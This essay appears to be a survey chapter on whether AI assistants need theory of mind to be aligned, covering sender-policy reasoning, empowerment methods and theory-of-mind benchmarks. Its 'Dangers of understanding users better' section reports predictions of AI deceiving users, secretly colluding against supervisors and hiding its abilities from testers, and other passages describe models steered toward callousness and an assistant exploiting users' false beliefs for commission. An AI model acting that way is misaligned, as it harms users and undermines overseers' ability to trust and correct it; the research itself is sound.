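General-purpose assistants pose a further difficulty because their role is not settled. Pharmacists have a long professional tradition, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society has yet to decide what it should expect of a general assistant. The same assistant may also fill several roles in an afternoon. A student who pastes in an essay might want an editor, who would rewrite a clumsy paragraph, or a tutor, who would help her rewrite it herself. The assistant can't work out which she wants from the norms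 of editing and tutoring, but once it knows, it can follow the norms of that role and has much less to find out.

### The best reply for everyone who might ask

Anthropic advises Claude to imagine all the people who might plausibly send a message, which helps it decide what to do when it knows almost nothing about the sender. In its constitution of January 2026, Anthropic says that Claude's decisions about how to respond are more like policies than individual choices, because so many people write to it. In one example, 1,000 people ask which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when combined. A few may intend harm, but most are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find elsewhere, so Claude should probably tell them all which chemicals not to mix.

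The reasoning can be put as a formula. Let q be the share of senders who would misuse the answer, h the harm each of them could do with it that they couldn't have done otherwise, and b the benefit to each of the others. Answering does more good than harm if

(1 − q) × b > q × h

Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 people asking about chemicals mean harm. The answer is worth 1 point to each of the others and adds 5 points of harm for each of the 10. The benefit is 990 points and the harm is 50, so Claude should answer. Now suppose that 1,000 people ask for help with a dangerous virus. The answer is worth 100 points to each of 999 researchers, but the remaining person would use it to do a million points of harm. That harm exceeds the total benefit of 99,900 points, so Claude should refuse everybody. Anthropic says that some tasks are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million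 could use them to harm others. It would allow other tasks even if most of the people asking meant ill, because those people could do little harm or the rest would benefit greatly.

This calculation uses a base rate, which is how common something is in a group, instead of the individual's intention. One advantage is that if Claude has to refuse, it can say that the person is probably asking for a good reason. Anthropic adds that thinking in terms of policies can help when someone splits a harmful task into pieces that look innocent individually.

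The exercise is closer to modelling the individual than it appears, however. The share of a message's senders who have a certain goal is the probability that a sender has that goal, given the message, which is the same quantity that Bayes' rule gives in the assistance game. The more information the assistant counts as part of the message, the more specific to the user that probability becomes. Claude should explain how to whittle a knife to someone who asks, but not to someone who says he wants to kill his sister with it. If a user says she is a nurse and asks about overdoses, Claude should be more willing to answer when the company running the service has said that it is for intensive-care teams, and more cautious when the company has said that users may be emotionally vulnerable. Each of these details narrows the group of people who could plausibly have sent the message. Once an assistant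 remembers months of conversations with a user, the group may contain only her, and the best policy for the group is then the best reply to her.

Claude also has no survey of why people ask about dangerous gases. To estimate q, it has to think of the reasons people might have, which itself requires theory of mind, though about people in general.

Base rates work badly for people who differ from the majority in ways that the message doesn't reveal. A written reply can partly make up for this by covering several cases at once. If someone asks how to fast for three days, the assistant can explain and add that people with kidney disease or an eating disorder shouldn't try it without seeing a doctor. Users can then work out which advice applies to them, unless they are wrong about themselves. A woman who wrongly believes that her kidneys are healthy, or who doesn't recognize that her eating is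 disordered, will conclude that the warning doesn't apply to her. An assistant that acts on a user's behalf often can't cover several cases, because it has to choose one action, such as whether to send a resignation letter.

### Keeping the user's options open

A more radical proposal is that an assistant should increase people's ability to affect the world and leave it to them to decide what to do with that ability. The technical term is empowerment. It measures how much influence a person's actions have on the future, using a quantity called mutual information:

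I(A; S) = Σ P(a) × P(s | a) × log₂[P(s | a) / P(s)]

Here a is an action the person might take and s is a possible state of the world at a later time. P(s | a) is the probability of that state if she takes that action, P(s) is its probability when her action is unknown, and the sum runs over every combination of action and state. The result is the average number of bits of information that knowing her action provides about the later state. Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment in 2005 and defined it as the largest value this result can take over all the ways she might choose her actions.

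*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) illustrates empowerment with two people locked in separate rooms, one of whom has a key. The person without a key will still be in her room whatever she does. The probability of that outcome is 1 whether or not we know her action, so P(s | a) and P(s) are equal, the logarithm of their ratio is 0, and her empowerment is 0 bits. Suppose the person with the key is equally likely to stay or leave. Her action determines where she will be, so P(s | a) is 1 while P(s) is ½, and her empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If she could reach any of four places with equal probability, it would be 2 bits. An assistant that aimed to increase empowerment would give a key to the person without one, without needing to know whether she wanted to go anywhere.

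Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made this practical for more complicated settings. Their assistant maximizes "effective empowerment", which is based on how the person actually behaves rather than the best possible behaviour, and adds up the mutual information over time, giving less weight to later moments. They tested it in *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated human who cooked while the assistant moved ingredients and dishes around. In all three kitchens it scored higher than an assistant that tried to infer the human's goals. In the most cramped kitchen it scored 91, an assistant that acted at random scored 69, and the goal-inferring assistant scored 39, so inferring goals badly was worse there than not trying to help.

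They also proved a link between empowerment and getting what one wants:

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

E is effective empowerment, J is the average reward that people with different goals obtain, β measures how reliably they act on those goals, and e is about 2.718. Greater empowerment therefore guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over everything they could want, that people could eventually reach any state, and that the assistant looks far enough ahead. Real goals aren't spread evenly, and a minimum for the average doesn't guarantee any particular person a minimum reward. The experiments involved no real people.

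Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to a language model that suggests code while a programmer types. Someone who has the key but is certain to leave has an effective empowerment of zero, because her action is fully predictable. Similarly, a programmer has little effective empowerment while typing routine, predictable code. The assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. Ellis and colleagues took finished programs, written by another AI model standing in for a human, and had a language model estimate how likely each continuation was. They then trained the assistant to suggest the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold. For example, suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next three pieces of code have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. The first two together have a probability of 0.81 and all three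 about 0.41, so the assistant learns to suggest two pieces and stop.

Eighteen programmers then tried this assistant and an untrained version of the same model whose suggestions had a length limit. Seventy-eight per cent said they would rather use the trained one. The programmers accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, against 6.2 per cent for the other, and deleted less of what they had accepted. It also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, and they were about half as long. The programmers may have preferred it partly because it interrupted them less, although that is also what the method was meant to achieve.

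Ellis and colleagues say that their approach doesn't try to infer the human's goal, and they didn't give the problem the programmer was solving to the language model that estimated the probabilities. But the method does depend on predicting what she will type next, so it uses a model of her behaviour, if not of her mind. This doesn't protect against predictable mistakes. If programmers often make the same mistake at the end of a loop, an assistant that learns to write what they would have written may make it for them.

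Empowerment deals better with some other mistakes. An assistant that looked only a moment ahead might help the thirsty man reach the bottle of gasoline, because that would give him one more option. One that looked further ahead would have a reason to keep it from him, because he could do very little after drinking it. The assistant wouldn't need to know that he thought the bottle contained gin. Nearly everyone has more options if they stay alive, healthy and solvent, so an assistant that protects people's options will meet many needs they couldn't have told it about.

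An assistant that tries to keep its users' options open will also get in the way of people who want fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which limits where they can go on holiday but is no reason for an assistant to hinder them. Or a gambler might ask an assistant to block every betting site on her phone because she wants to lose the option of using them. An assistant that kept her options open would leave the sites available. Yet some requests that close off options are mistakes, such as deleting the only complete backup in the belief that there is another. To tell the two kinds of request apart, an assistant needs to know why the user is asking.

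Empowering one person can also disempower others. Yang and colleagues placed a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant in small grid worlds. The assistant aimed to empower only the user, and could move boxes that blocked people's way. In 27 to 96 per cent of randomly generated layouts, depending on the conditions, the bystander ended up with less influence than under a comparison assistant. An office assistant could do something similar by reserving all the good meeting rooms for one manager. Assistants that infer the user's goal can also disempower bystanders, so this isn't an argument for inferring goals instead.

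### How much modelling is left

Of these proposals, only empowerment lets the assistant avoid working out the user's beliefs and goals, and only where having more options is good for her. In Riemer and colleagues' argument, the assistant doesn't need an explicit description of her mind, but it must still respond differently to users who think differently. The other proposals reduce the modelling or give it to someone else. A user who answers a question does part of the modelling herself. The people who establish a profession's norms do much of it in advance, and an assistant that chooses the best reply for everyone who might send a message models a group instead of one person.

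For routine requests, these methods together may leave the assistant almost nothing to infer about the individual user. They leave the most to infer when a user has an unusual false belief that no rule anticipates and no question happens to touch on, and that only someone thinking about what she might believe could detect in her message.

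## The case that understanding users is not enough

People who hold the third view argue that perspective-taking is a neutral skill, and that alignment depends on what an assistant uses it for. They point out that a good doctor and a successful swindler can both be excellent at understanding people. The doctor notices that a patient is too embarrassed to mention a symptom, and asks about it in a way that makes it easy to answer. The swindler uses the same skill to notice that a widow is lonely, and rings her every evening until she trusts him with her savings.

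Suppose 100 people ask an assistant about tax advisers. Their tax returns are so simple that paying an adviser £300 would be a waste, but 80 of them believe the law requires one, while the other 20 know it doesn't. The assistant's company has trained it to earn commission. If it just lists some advisers, the 80 mistaken users will hire one and the other 20 won't. If it says that an adviser is optional but could save them a stressful weekend, half of each group will hire one. An assistant that can't tell the groups apart makes the most sales, 80, by sending everyone the list. One that can tell them apart sends the list to the 80 and the sales pitch to the 20, and makes 90 sales, so its better understanding costs users another £3,000.

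An assistant trained to save people money could use the same information to correct the 80 who are mistaken. In general, an assistant that makes the best use of extra information about its users can expect to do at least as well by its own measure of success as it would without it, whatever that measure is. The assistance game assumes that the human and the robot receive the same payoff, so it shows what an assistant gains from understanding a person whose goal it already shares. It doesn't show that understanding her would make the assistant share her goal.

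### Understanding and kindness in people

Children who are better at understanding others, an ability called theory of mind, are only slightly kinder on average, which suggests that understanding is not enough to make people kind. *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood* (Imuta, Henry and colleagues, 2016) combined 76 studies of 6,432 children aged 2 to 12 and found a correlation of 0.19 between theory of mind and prosocial behaviour (helping, cooperating and comforting). If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 56 per cent of children with above-average theory of mind are also above average in prosocial behaviour, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated.

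The link was about equally strong whether the tests concerned thoughts or emotions, and slightly stronger in children aged six or older. Imuta and colleagues describe it as relatively weak. The studies measured children's understanding and kindness at the same time, so they can't show that understanding causes kindness. Children who like helping might get more practice at working out what others need. A weak link also allows many exceptions. Street cites research in which ringleaders of bullying had better theory of mind than their followers, their victims and the children who defended the victims.

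Psychopathy is the usual example of understanding without concern. Psychopathic traits include callousness, manipulativeness and impulsiveness, and people have them to varying degrees. Singer's review described theory of mind in psychopathy as intact, which is a little too strong. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies of 7,463 people, using only tests with right and wrong answers, and found a correlation of −0.126 between psychopathic traits and theory of mind. By the same calculation as before, about 46 per cent of people with above-average psychopathic traits would have above-average theory of mind. The typical study had only about a 22 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small, which may be why some researchers concluded that there was none.

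Song and colleagues also found that the impairment was slightly greater for traits such as manipulativeness and callousness than for impulsive and antisocial ones. We would expect the opposite if manipulative people were unusually good at understanding others. The evidence fits the more modest claim that callous people can understand others nearly as well as anyone else.

*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports an online study of 318 adults that also measured concern for others. People scored higher on psychopathy if they reported little sympathy for others or some pleasure in others' pain. Their own ratings of how well they understood other people's emotions did not help predict their psychopathy scores. However, callousness is part of the definition of psychopathy, so some link with low concern was almost guaranteed. People may also be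 poor judges of how well they understand others.

Failing a test of whether one understands other people's beliefs is also no evidence that a person or an assistant lacks concern for them. Many autistic children in the 1985 study failed to predict that Sally would look in her basket, but the test doesn't measure whether a child would be sorry that Sally had lost her marble, or would help her find it. Somebody can misjudge what another person believes and still care a great deal about what happens to her.

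### From people to language models

We can't infer from these correlations how understanding and concern are related in a language model. They describe differences among people, nearly all of whom have some of both, so they can't show what would happen if someone had one and completely lacked the other. People also acquire both while growing up among others who can reward or punish them, whereas a language model learns from text about kind and cruel people alike, and its developer then chooses which behaviour to reinforce.

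Some experiments have looked for the same separation inside models. Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, compared the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.3 when it answered as a manipulative person and as a kind one. They identified three patterns of activity associated with the manipulative answers, strengthened them, and gave the model questionnaires. On a five-point scale, its callousness score rose from 1.77 to 3.73, while its score for understanding emotions fell only from 3.92 to 3.50. Its willingness to let a misunderstanding continue when it stood to gain rose from 2.00 to 3.60, but its willingness to hide a car's defect from a buyer stayed at the minimum.

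Lulla and colleagues got a similar result by training models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to give the most Machiavellian answers to 36 questionnaire items. The models' average score fell from 4.64 to 2.39 on a scale where lower scores mean more pleasure in other people's suffering. Their rating for understanding emotions barely changed, from 3.62 to 3.63.

These ratings come from the models' descriptions of themselves, though, so they don't show how well the altered models could understand other people. In Berg and Lulla's study, a short instruction to be "a deeply Machiavellian person" was enough to raise the callousness rating to the maximum of 5 and the rating for understanding emotions to 4.27. A better test would be to ask the altered models what particular users believe and check the answers.

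### Proposals for adding concern

In *Preventing antisocial robots* (*Science Robotics*, 2023), Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues argue that developers need to add affective empathy to understanding. They say that most work on artificial empathy aims at recognizing emotions or acting sympathetically, and that this promotes sociopathic behaviour. They think preventing that behaviour will require AI that is itself vulnerable, so that things can go well or badly for it.

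Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, explains how this might work, drawing on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who co-wrote the proposal. Engineers would program a system to treat certain internal variables as its own health and to keep them in balance. Harming somebody would upset the balance, and helping would restore it. Crable says such systems may be "some ways off".

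Another of the authors, Kingson Man, has tested the idea in a simulation. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, modelled two agents that both need energy. Only one of them has food, and at each step it can eat or pass food to its partner. Its training rewards it for reducing a quantity called drive, written D, which is about 0.05 for an agent with high energy and 3 for one with low energy. When D depended only on the agent's own energy, it rarely passed any food, even if it could observe that its partner was hungry. In another version, Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to the agent's own:

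D = D(self) + 0.5 × D(partner)

If the agent was well fed and its partner was hungry, D was now about 0.05 + 1.5 = 1.55, and passing food could reduce it to less than 0.1. Agents trained this way learned to share.

The result follows almost directly from the design. An agent rewarded only for its own energy has no reason to give food away, however clearly it sees that another agent is hungry. In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) reproduced the pattern in a simpler, hand-built agent and acknowledged this limitation. Without the added link, information about the partner could not affect the agent's choices, so the experiment can't show that observation would never lead to helping in a more complex system.

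The simulation also gives little support to the idea that a caring system must be vulnerable. Under Yoshida and Man's formula, the agent's reward is the reward for looking after itself plus half of a reward for looking after its partner. An agent with no needs of its own, rewarded only for its partner's energy, would have just as much reason to pass the food, because its partner's welfare would still be among its aims. Sharing a user's distress could even backfire, because an assistant that can detect distress only from what she writes could relieve its own distress by discouraging her from mentioning hers. Neither simulation involved language models or people.

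Hewson (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, would build concern into the training of a language model. He argues that models that don't understand that people have thoughts can't be expected to understand that they have values. But he also warns that an AI with bad motives could use theory of mind against us. He therefore wants to give models a motive he calls kindness, which means choosing the action that maximizes

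Σⱼ E[Σₖ γ^(k − t) × Rⱼ(k)]

Here Rⱼ(k) is the reward that person j receives at time k, and t is the present. E means the expected value, and the sums run over every person the model represents and all future times. The number γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one.

To estimate these rewards in a conversation, the model would draft a reply, then swap the speakers' names to put itself in the user's position. It would predict how she would respond and how rewarding she would find the exchange. Training would reinforce the replies with high predicted rewards. Separate parts of the network would learn to make predictions and to choose replies, so that the predictions stay impartial.

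Hewson says that the design is untested and that current models can't run it. He has not yet worked out how the model would infer other people's rewards, and the design assumes that those rewards resemble the model's own. For now, he also counts only rewards received during the conversation. An assistant trained that way could score well by handing the thirsty man the bottle of gasoline, because he would thank the assistant before he drank any.

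### Dangers of understanding users better

An assistant that understands people better could become more dangerous, even if it has no bad intentions. Street suggests that it could be better at deceiving users, at influencing what they buy or how they vote, and at pleasing them now in ways that hurt their long-term goals. People who feel understood may reveal too much or come to depend on the assistant. Users who seem less knowledgeable may get worse answers. People who can afford an assistant that is good at reading others could gain an advantage in negotiations over those who can't. In simulated negotiations that Street cites, agents scored higher with each added layer of reasoning of the form "I think that you think", up to five layers.

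*A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) adds that models might infer private beliefs and preferences from seemingly innocuous conversations, which would help criminals personalize scams. AI agents might also exploit one another or secretly cooperate against the people supervising them, and a misaligned model might hide how well it understands people when researchers test it.

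These are mostly predictions, and Street asks researchers to check whether they come true. Nguyen cites experiments in which models deceived people, but a model can deceive someone without working out what that person believes. Researchers could test whether understanding is responsible by giving the same assistant either accurate notes about each user or notes about somebody else, and comparing how often it talks people into something against their interests. If it succeeded equally often with the wrong notes, understanding the individual user would not be the cause. Researchers have since measured flattery and manipulation by assistants directly.

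Understanding a user can put her privacy at risk even when the assistant's aims are good, so understanding isn't neutral. Suppose an assistant correctly infers from a user's questions that she is pregnant, and uses this only to give her safer advice about medicines. If it also stores the inference, her employer might see it, or a hacker might steal it.

### Good intentions and bad guesses

Defenders of the first view can accept most of this, because understanding users could be necessary for alignment without being sufficient. If the assistant advising the 100 taxpayers aims to save them money but assumes they all know that an adviser is optional, it will answer their questions by listing some advisers. The 80 mistaken users will each waste £300, as they would have with the assistant that earned commission. In Street's example, a user says how badly he wants an expensive new car. A well-meaning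 assistant with access to his money might buy it, when he really wanted to open a savings account.

The simulations of concern also support this reply. In one version of Yoshida and Man's experiment, the agent's drive included its partner's, but the agent couldn't observe the partner's energy. It passed food very often, supplying more than the partner needed. When it could also observe the partner's energy, it learned to pass food when the partner was hungry. When Sanyal fed the hand-built agent an incorrect reading of its partner's energy, the agent stopped helping altogether.

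But the partner's energy is a fact about its body, like a user's kidney disease, and the agents didn't have to work out what anybody believed. The simulations therefore show that a helper needs accurate information about others' needs, which is less than the first view claims. The 80 taxpayers lose money because of a false belief. A well-meaning assistant could protect them by noticing the belief, or by telling everyone who asks that an adviser is optional.

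## What theory-of-mind tests show and what they miss

Researchers have mostly tested whether language models can notice false beliefs like those of the 80 taxpayers by giving them stories, such as the one about Sally and her marble, and asking what a character thinks or will do. They have disagreed since 2023 about what the answers show. Models have improved quickly, but they can often find the right answer without using any information about the character's mind.

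### Early scores and altered stories

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models 40 false-belief tasks. The results led him to suggest that theory of mind might have emerged in them spontaneously, as Tong, Yue and colleagues recount in *CogToM* (2026). The cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman then made small changes to false-belief stories, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that had been passing, began to fail.

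For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles, since recent models may have seen the originals in training. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, labels it "nike shoes", and then reads the label. Anthropic's model Claude, answering without reasoning first, said Jake would believe the box contained Nike shoes, although he had packed the toys himself. When the experimenters asked why, Claude changed its answer. In the usual version of this test, the character hasn't seen inside the container and is misled by the label. A model that had learned only that people in such stories believe the label would get the usual version right but be wrong about Jake.

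Natalie Shapira and colleagues raised the same suspicion in their paper *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious movements by the person questioning it. Language models might likewise be responding to some feature of the stories that happens to correlate with the right answer.

Comparisons with people gave mixed results. According to de Haan and colleagues, a 2023 study found that most models did worse than children aged seven to ten on some tests. A 2024 study by Street and others found that two models, GPT-4 and Flan-PaLM, performed at or near adult level on questions about what one person thinks another person thinks. Also in 2024, Strachan and colleagues tested models and people on five types of task. Riemer and colleagues list that study among several that relied only on questions and answers to credit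 models with human-level theory of mind.

De Haan and colleagues think the models could already solve theory-of-mind problems to a large extent, but that odd wording in the altered stories easily caused them to make mistakes. That may well be right, but the weakness would still affect users, because they often word things oddly.

### Conversations and wider tests

Asking about the same belief in several ways makes shortcuts harder to use. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) does this with about 10,000 questions on 256 conversations. In one conversation, Kailey goes to get a coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others that her new dog is a golden retriever. The model reads the whole conversation, then has to say what breed Kailey would think the dog is, first in its own words and then by choosing between two answers. It also has to list everyone who knows the breed, and answer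 yes or no to whether each person knows it. The wrong answers about Kailey's belief share more words with the conversation than the right ones do, so a model that only matches words will tend to choose them.

All of these questions depend on working out who heard what. Kim and colleagues counted how often a model answered every type of question about the same piece of information correctly, leaving out the free-form question so that they could compare models with people. Students succeeded on 87.5 per cent of the sets they tried. GPT-4, even when told to think step by step, succeeded on 26.6 per cent in June 2023 and 14.8 per cent in October. Models did much better at choosing between two descriptions of Kailey's belief than at listing who knew the breed, although being sure what Kailey believes requires knowing what she missed. An assistant with this weakness might correctly tell a user's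 accountant that the user hasn't heard about her refund, then write to the user about "the refund" as though she had.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *ToMBench* to cover more than false beliefs. It has 2,860 multiple-choice questions, which they wrote themselves so that models could not have seen them in training. In one story, Mike wins a piano competition and his brother praises him. The model has to say what Mike probably feels, which is pride. It then has to choose the best of four explanations for why he actually feels guilty, which is that his brother has been working constantly to pay for the lessons.

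Twenty graduate students averaged 85.4 per cent on ToMBench, and the best version of GPT-4 averaged 75.3. On the false-belief questions, however, GPT-4 did better than the students. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the rigid pattern of such stories, in which one person moves something while another is away, and to the many examples available for models to learn from. High scores on false-belief questions, the type that started the dispute, may therefore have meant less than high scores on the other types.

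Any fixed test gets easier as models improve, and its questions may end up in their training data. Explore-ToM, which Melanie Sclar and colleagues published in 2025, addresses this by using a program to generate stories that models are likely to get wrong.

### Scores of more recent models

By January 2026 the older kinds of question had become easy for models. Tong and colleagues tested 22 models on 46 kinds of task, most of them adapted from psychology. Llama-2 models, which Meta released in 2023, got between 45 and 55 per cent right, while GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, both from late 2025, got more than 80. The kinds of question used in earlier benchmarks tended to be among the easiest, on which the 22 models averaged between 90 and 100 per cent. The models also did very well on questions about emotions and remarks not meant literally.

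The models did badly at working out what somebody else can see, hear or feel. Their median score on these tasks was about 20 per cent, no better than guessing among four options. Tong and colleagues made the models pick an option straight away, so some might have done better with time to reason. The weakness would matter little to someone who wants a letter shortened, but it could matter to someone wiring a socket from behind, for whom left and right are reversed.

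De Haan and colleagues tested models that can reason before answering, including GPT-5, Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. On stories like Sally's, nearly all their answers were correct. On the altered stories, Claude got full marks on ten of 14 questions when it reasoned first, up from four when it didn't. But no model got full marks on either of two alterations. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves. Lin moves it to a suitcase, and Adu comes back. De Haan and colleagues reason that Adu can see where the flower is because it is on the suitcase, not inside it. Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and said Adu would look on the chest.

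This could be the pattern-matching that critics suspected. De Haan and colleagues suggest, more charitably, that the change is trivial only to someone who can picture the room. The scoring is also a little harsh, since a person might well glance at the chest before noticing the flower elsewhere.

De Haan and colleagues cite a more worrying result from a 2025 paper, which tested models on reworded stories in the style of Sally and Anne. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was right about every character with a false belief but only 36 per cent of those with true ones. The older GPT-4o did better on true beliefs (80.5 per cent) than on false ones (38.5 per cent). On a test that contained only false beliefs, o1-preview would have had a perfect score. An assistant that made o1-preview's errors about its users would often correct mistakes they hadn't made.

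In the same 2025 paper, o1-preview answered every question correctly in 44.4 per cent of FANToM's question sets, compared with 37.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 11.1 per cent for GPT-4o. Reasoning seems to have helped most when a model had to be consistent. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are better evidence of the effect of reasoning than of what the best models can do now.

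### Predicting a move and answering it

Someone who knows what another person will do can still respond badly. Riemer and colleagues therefore distinguish two abilities. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what another agent will do, or to say what it believes or wants. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to a particular partner. They measure the literal kind by comparing predictions with what the partner actually does, and the functional kind by regret:

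Regret = Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward the model receives in round t, and r*ₜ is the reward it would have received by playing the best strategy against that partner. The sum runs over all the rounds, so a model that plays perfectly has a regret of zero.

Riemer and colleagues had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays rock, the best strategy is always to play paper, which earns 1 point per round. Choosing at random earns 0 on average, so its regret, or shortfall from the best strategy, is 1 point per round.

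LLAMA-2 70B Chat, the largest Llama-2 chat model, correctly predicted its partner's move 92.1 per cent of the time, but its regret was 0.857 per round, not much better than choosing at random. If it had always played the move that beat its prediction, its regret would have been about 0.119. Acting on a wrong prediction leads to a draw or a loss, which scores 1 or 2 points less than a win, or 1.5 less on average, and the model was wrong 7.9 per cent of the time (0.079 × 1.5 ≈ 0.119). A simple program that kept a table of which moves had worked had a regret of 0.083.

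The researchers asked for the predictions and the moves in separate prompts, so the model could choose a move without using its prediction. They tried to close the gap between prediction and play by giving another model, Mixtral, its own predictions before it moved. The predictions were right 92 per cent of the time, but Mixtral still lost 0.643 per round. When they told Llama 3 70B what its partner was about to play, its regret was 0.238, still worse than that of the simple program, which wasn't told.

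In early experiments, the models played rock, paper and scissors about equally often. In game theory, this is the recommended strategy against an opponent who might do anything, because it leaves no pattern to exploit. But against an opponent who always plays rock, it misses the chance to win by playing paper every time. An assistant could make a similar mistake with users. It might say yes when asked whether a nurse knows what insulin does, but still explain insulin to her the way it does to everyone else.

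Training models to reason has narrowed this gap in some cases. When Riemer and colleagues tested a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 against the partner with one move, its regret was 0.074, slightly lower than the simple program's. But it predicted its partner's move only 63.7 per cent of the time, and would have lost 0.544 per round if it had followed its own predictions. This fits their argument that an agent can adapt to a partner without an explicit model of it, although the separate question may not have elicited what the model had worked out while playing.

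The improvement didn't extend to every partner. The R1 model lost 0.906 per round at rock, paper, scissors against a partner that played tit-for-tat, responding to the model's own moves. With a tit-for-tat partner, it did very well in a coordination game but far worse than the simple program in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Users are more like the tit-for-tat partner than the one that always plays rock, because what they say next depends on what the assistant just said.

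### Tests in which models have to act

SimpleToM, a benchmark by Yuling Gu and colleagues, looks for the same gap in stories. It tests whether models can infer a character's mental state when asked directly, and whether they use that inference to answer other questions. Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. A model might correctly say that she doesn't know the milk is sour, yet predict that she will complain to the cashier instead of paying. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites SimpleToM as evidence that models can pass false-belief tests and still fail to use that information when choosing actions.

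EnactToM has models act as agents who share a simulated house. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms, knows things the others don't, and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent may know which cabinet an object belongs on while another has to put it there. The agents succeed if everything is in the right place at the end. The researchers then ask each agent what another agent knows. They kept only tasks that agents could complete when they all had full information, so failures shouldn't be due to trouble opening doors or finding the kitchen.

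Juneja and colleagues emphasize that none of the seven models they tested completed any of the harder tasks in all three attempts. On average, the models correctly answered 45 per cent of the questions about what others knew. Comparing these results exaggerates the gap between completing tasks and answering questions, because the first requires success in all three attempts and the second is the average for one attempt. Gemini-Pro completed 6.7 per cent of the harder tasks per attempt. If the attempts were independent and the tasks equally difficult, a model with that rate would succeed in all three attempts only about three times in 10,000.

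The average results per attempt are more informative. For the four models with complete results, they were:

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Standard questions answered | Harder tasks completed | Harder questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

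On the standard tasks, both Gemini models acted successfully more often than they answered correctly, but on the harder tasks all four models answered much better than they acted. The gap on the harder tasks is partly a product of the method. Juneja and colleagues produced those tasks by showing a task-writing program mainly examples that models had failed to complete, which selected for failures of action, and the questions that came with them turned out to be easier. The results show that models of early 2026 often failed to coordinate, but not that models are generally better at describing minds than at dealing with them.

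Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In one, an agent told its partners which cabinet to use only after they had put the object on the wrong one and used up their messages. In another, an agent kept asking a partner to do something in a room it couldn't enter. People who delegate work to an assistant could run into similar trouble if it tells them about a problem only after they have acted on the wrong information.

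Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) removed the house and the messages in *Beyond Sally-Anne*. In their game, two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and must choose the same word without communicating. For example, one might be a baker and the other a chemist, with the words "bread", "flask", "mixture" and "day". If each knows the other's profession, "mixture" is the natural choice because it suits both. If only the baker knows both professions, the chemist has no reason to think of baking, so the baker should choose "flask" and the chemist should expect that. If neither knows the other's profession, both should choose "day", which relates to neither profession.

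Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time when at least one player knew the professions. When only one player knew them, most of the other 13 models chose the expected word in only 20 to 30 per cent of games, often because the better-informed player did not account for how little its partner knew. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly unless the prompt told it to consider its partner's identity and knowledge.

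This is good but qualified evidence that at least one recent model can use what it knows about a partner's ignorance. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only leading model in the test, and it also wrote the scenarios. It had the advantage of playing with a copy of itself, which might associate words in the same way. A user is much less predictable. Both players also learned from their prompts exactly who knew what, which an assistant usually has to work out.

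### When the user is the one who is wrong

In all these tests, the person with the false belief is a character or another player. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) looked instead at beliefs that users state as their own. They took 500 true statements from reference works and altered each one slightly to make a false version. They put both versions into 13 types of question to make a benchmark called KaBLE, and tested 15 models on it, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama.

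One type of question has the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", where p is one of the statements. The model can answer yes, no or undeterminable, and the right answer is always yes. The models' average accuracy was 92.1 per cent when p was true but only 54.4 per cent when it was false. In one example, the speaker says she believes cracking her knuckles will give her arthritis, then asks whether she believes it. GPT-4o replied that it couldn't tell. When the false belief belonged to James or Mary rather than the speaker, the models' average rose to 80.7 per cent.

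Suzgun and colleagues worry about what this would mean in healthcare and counselling, where a professional has to recognize what a person believes even when it is false. If the models really couldn't distinguish what a user believes from what is true, that would be a basic failure of perspective-taking. It would also affect the user who thinks she has to hire a tax adviser, since an assistant that hasn't recognized her belief can't explain why it is wrong.

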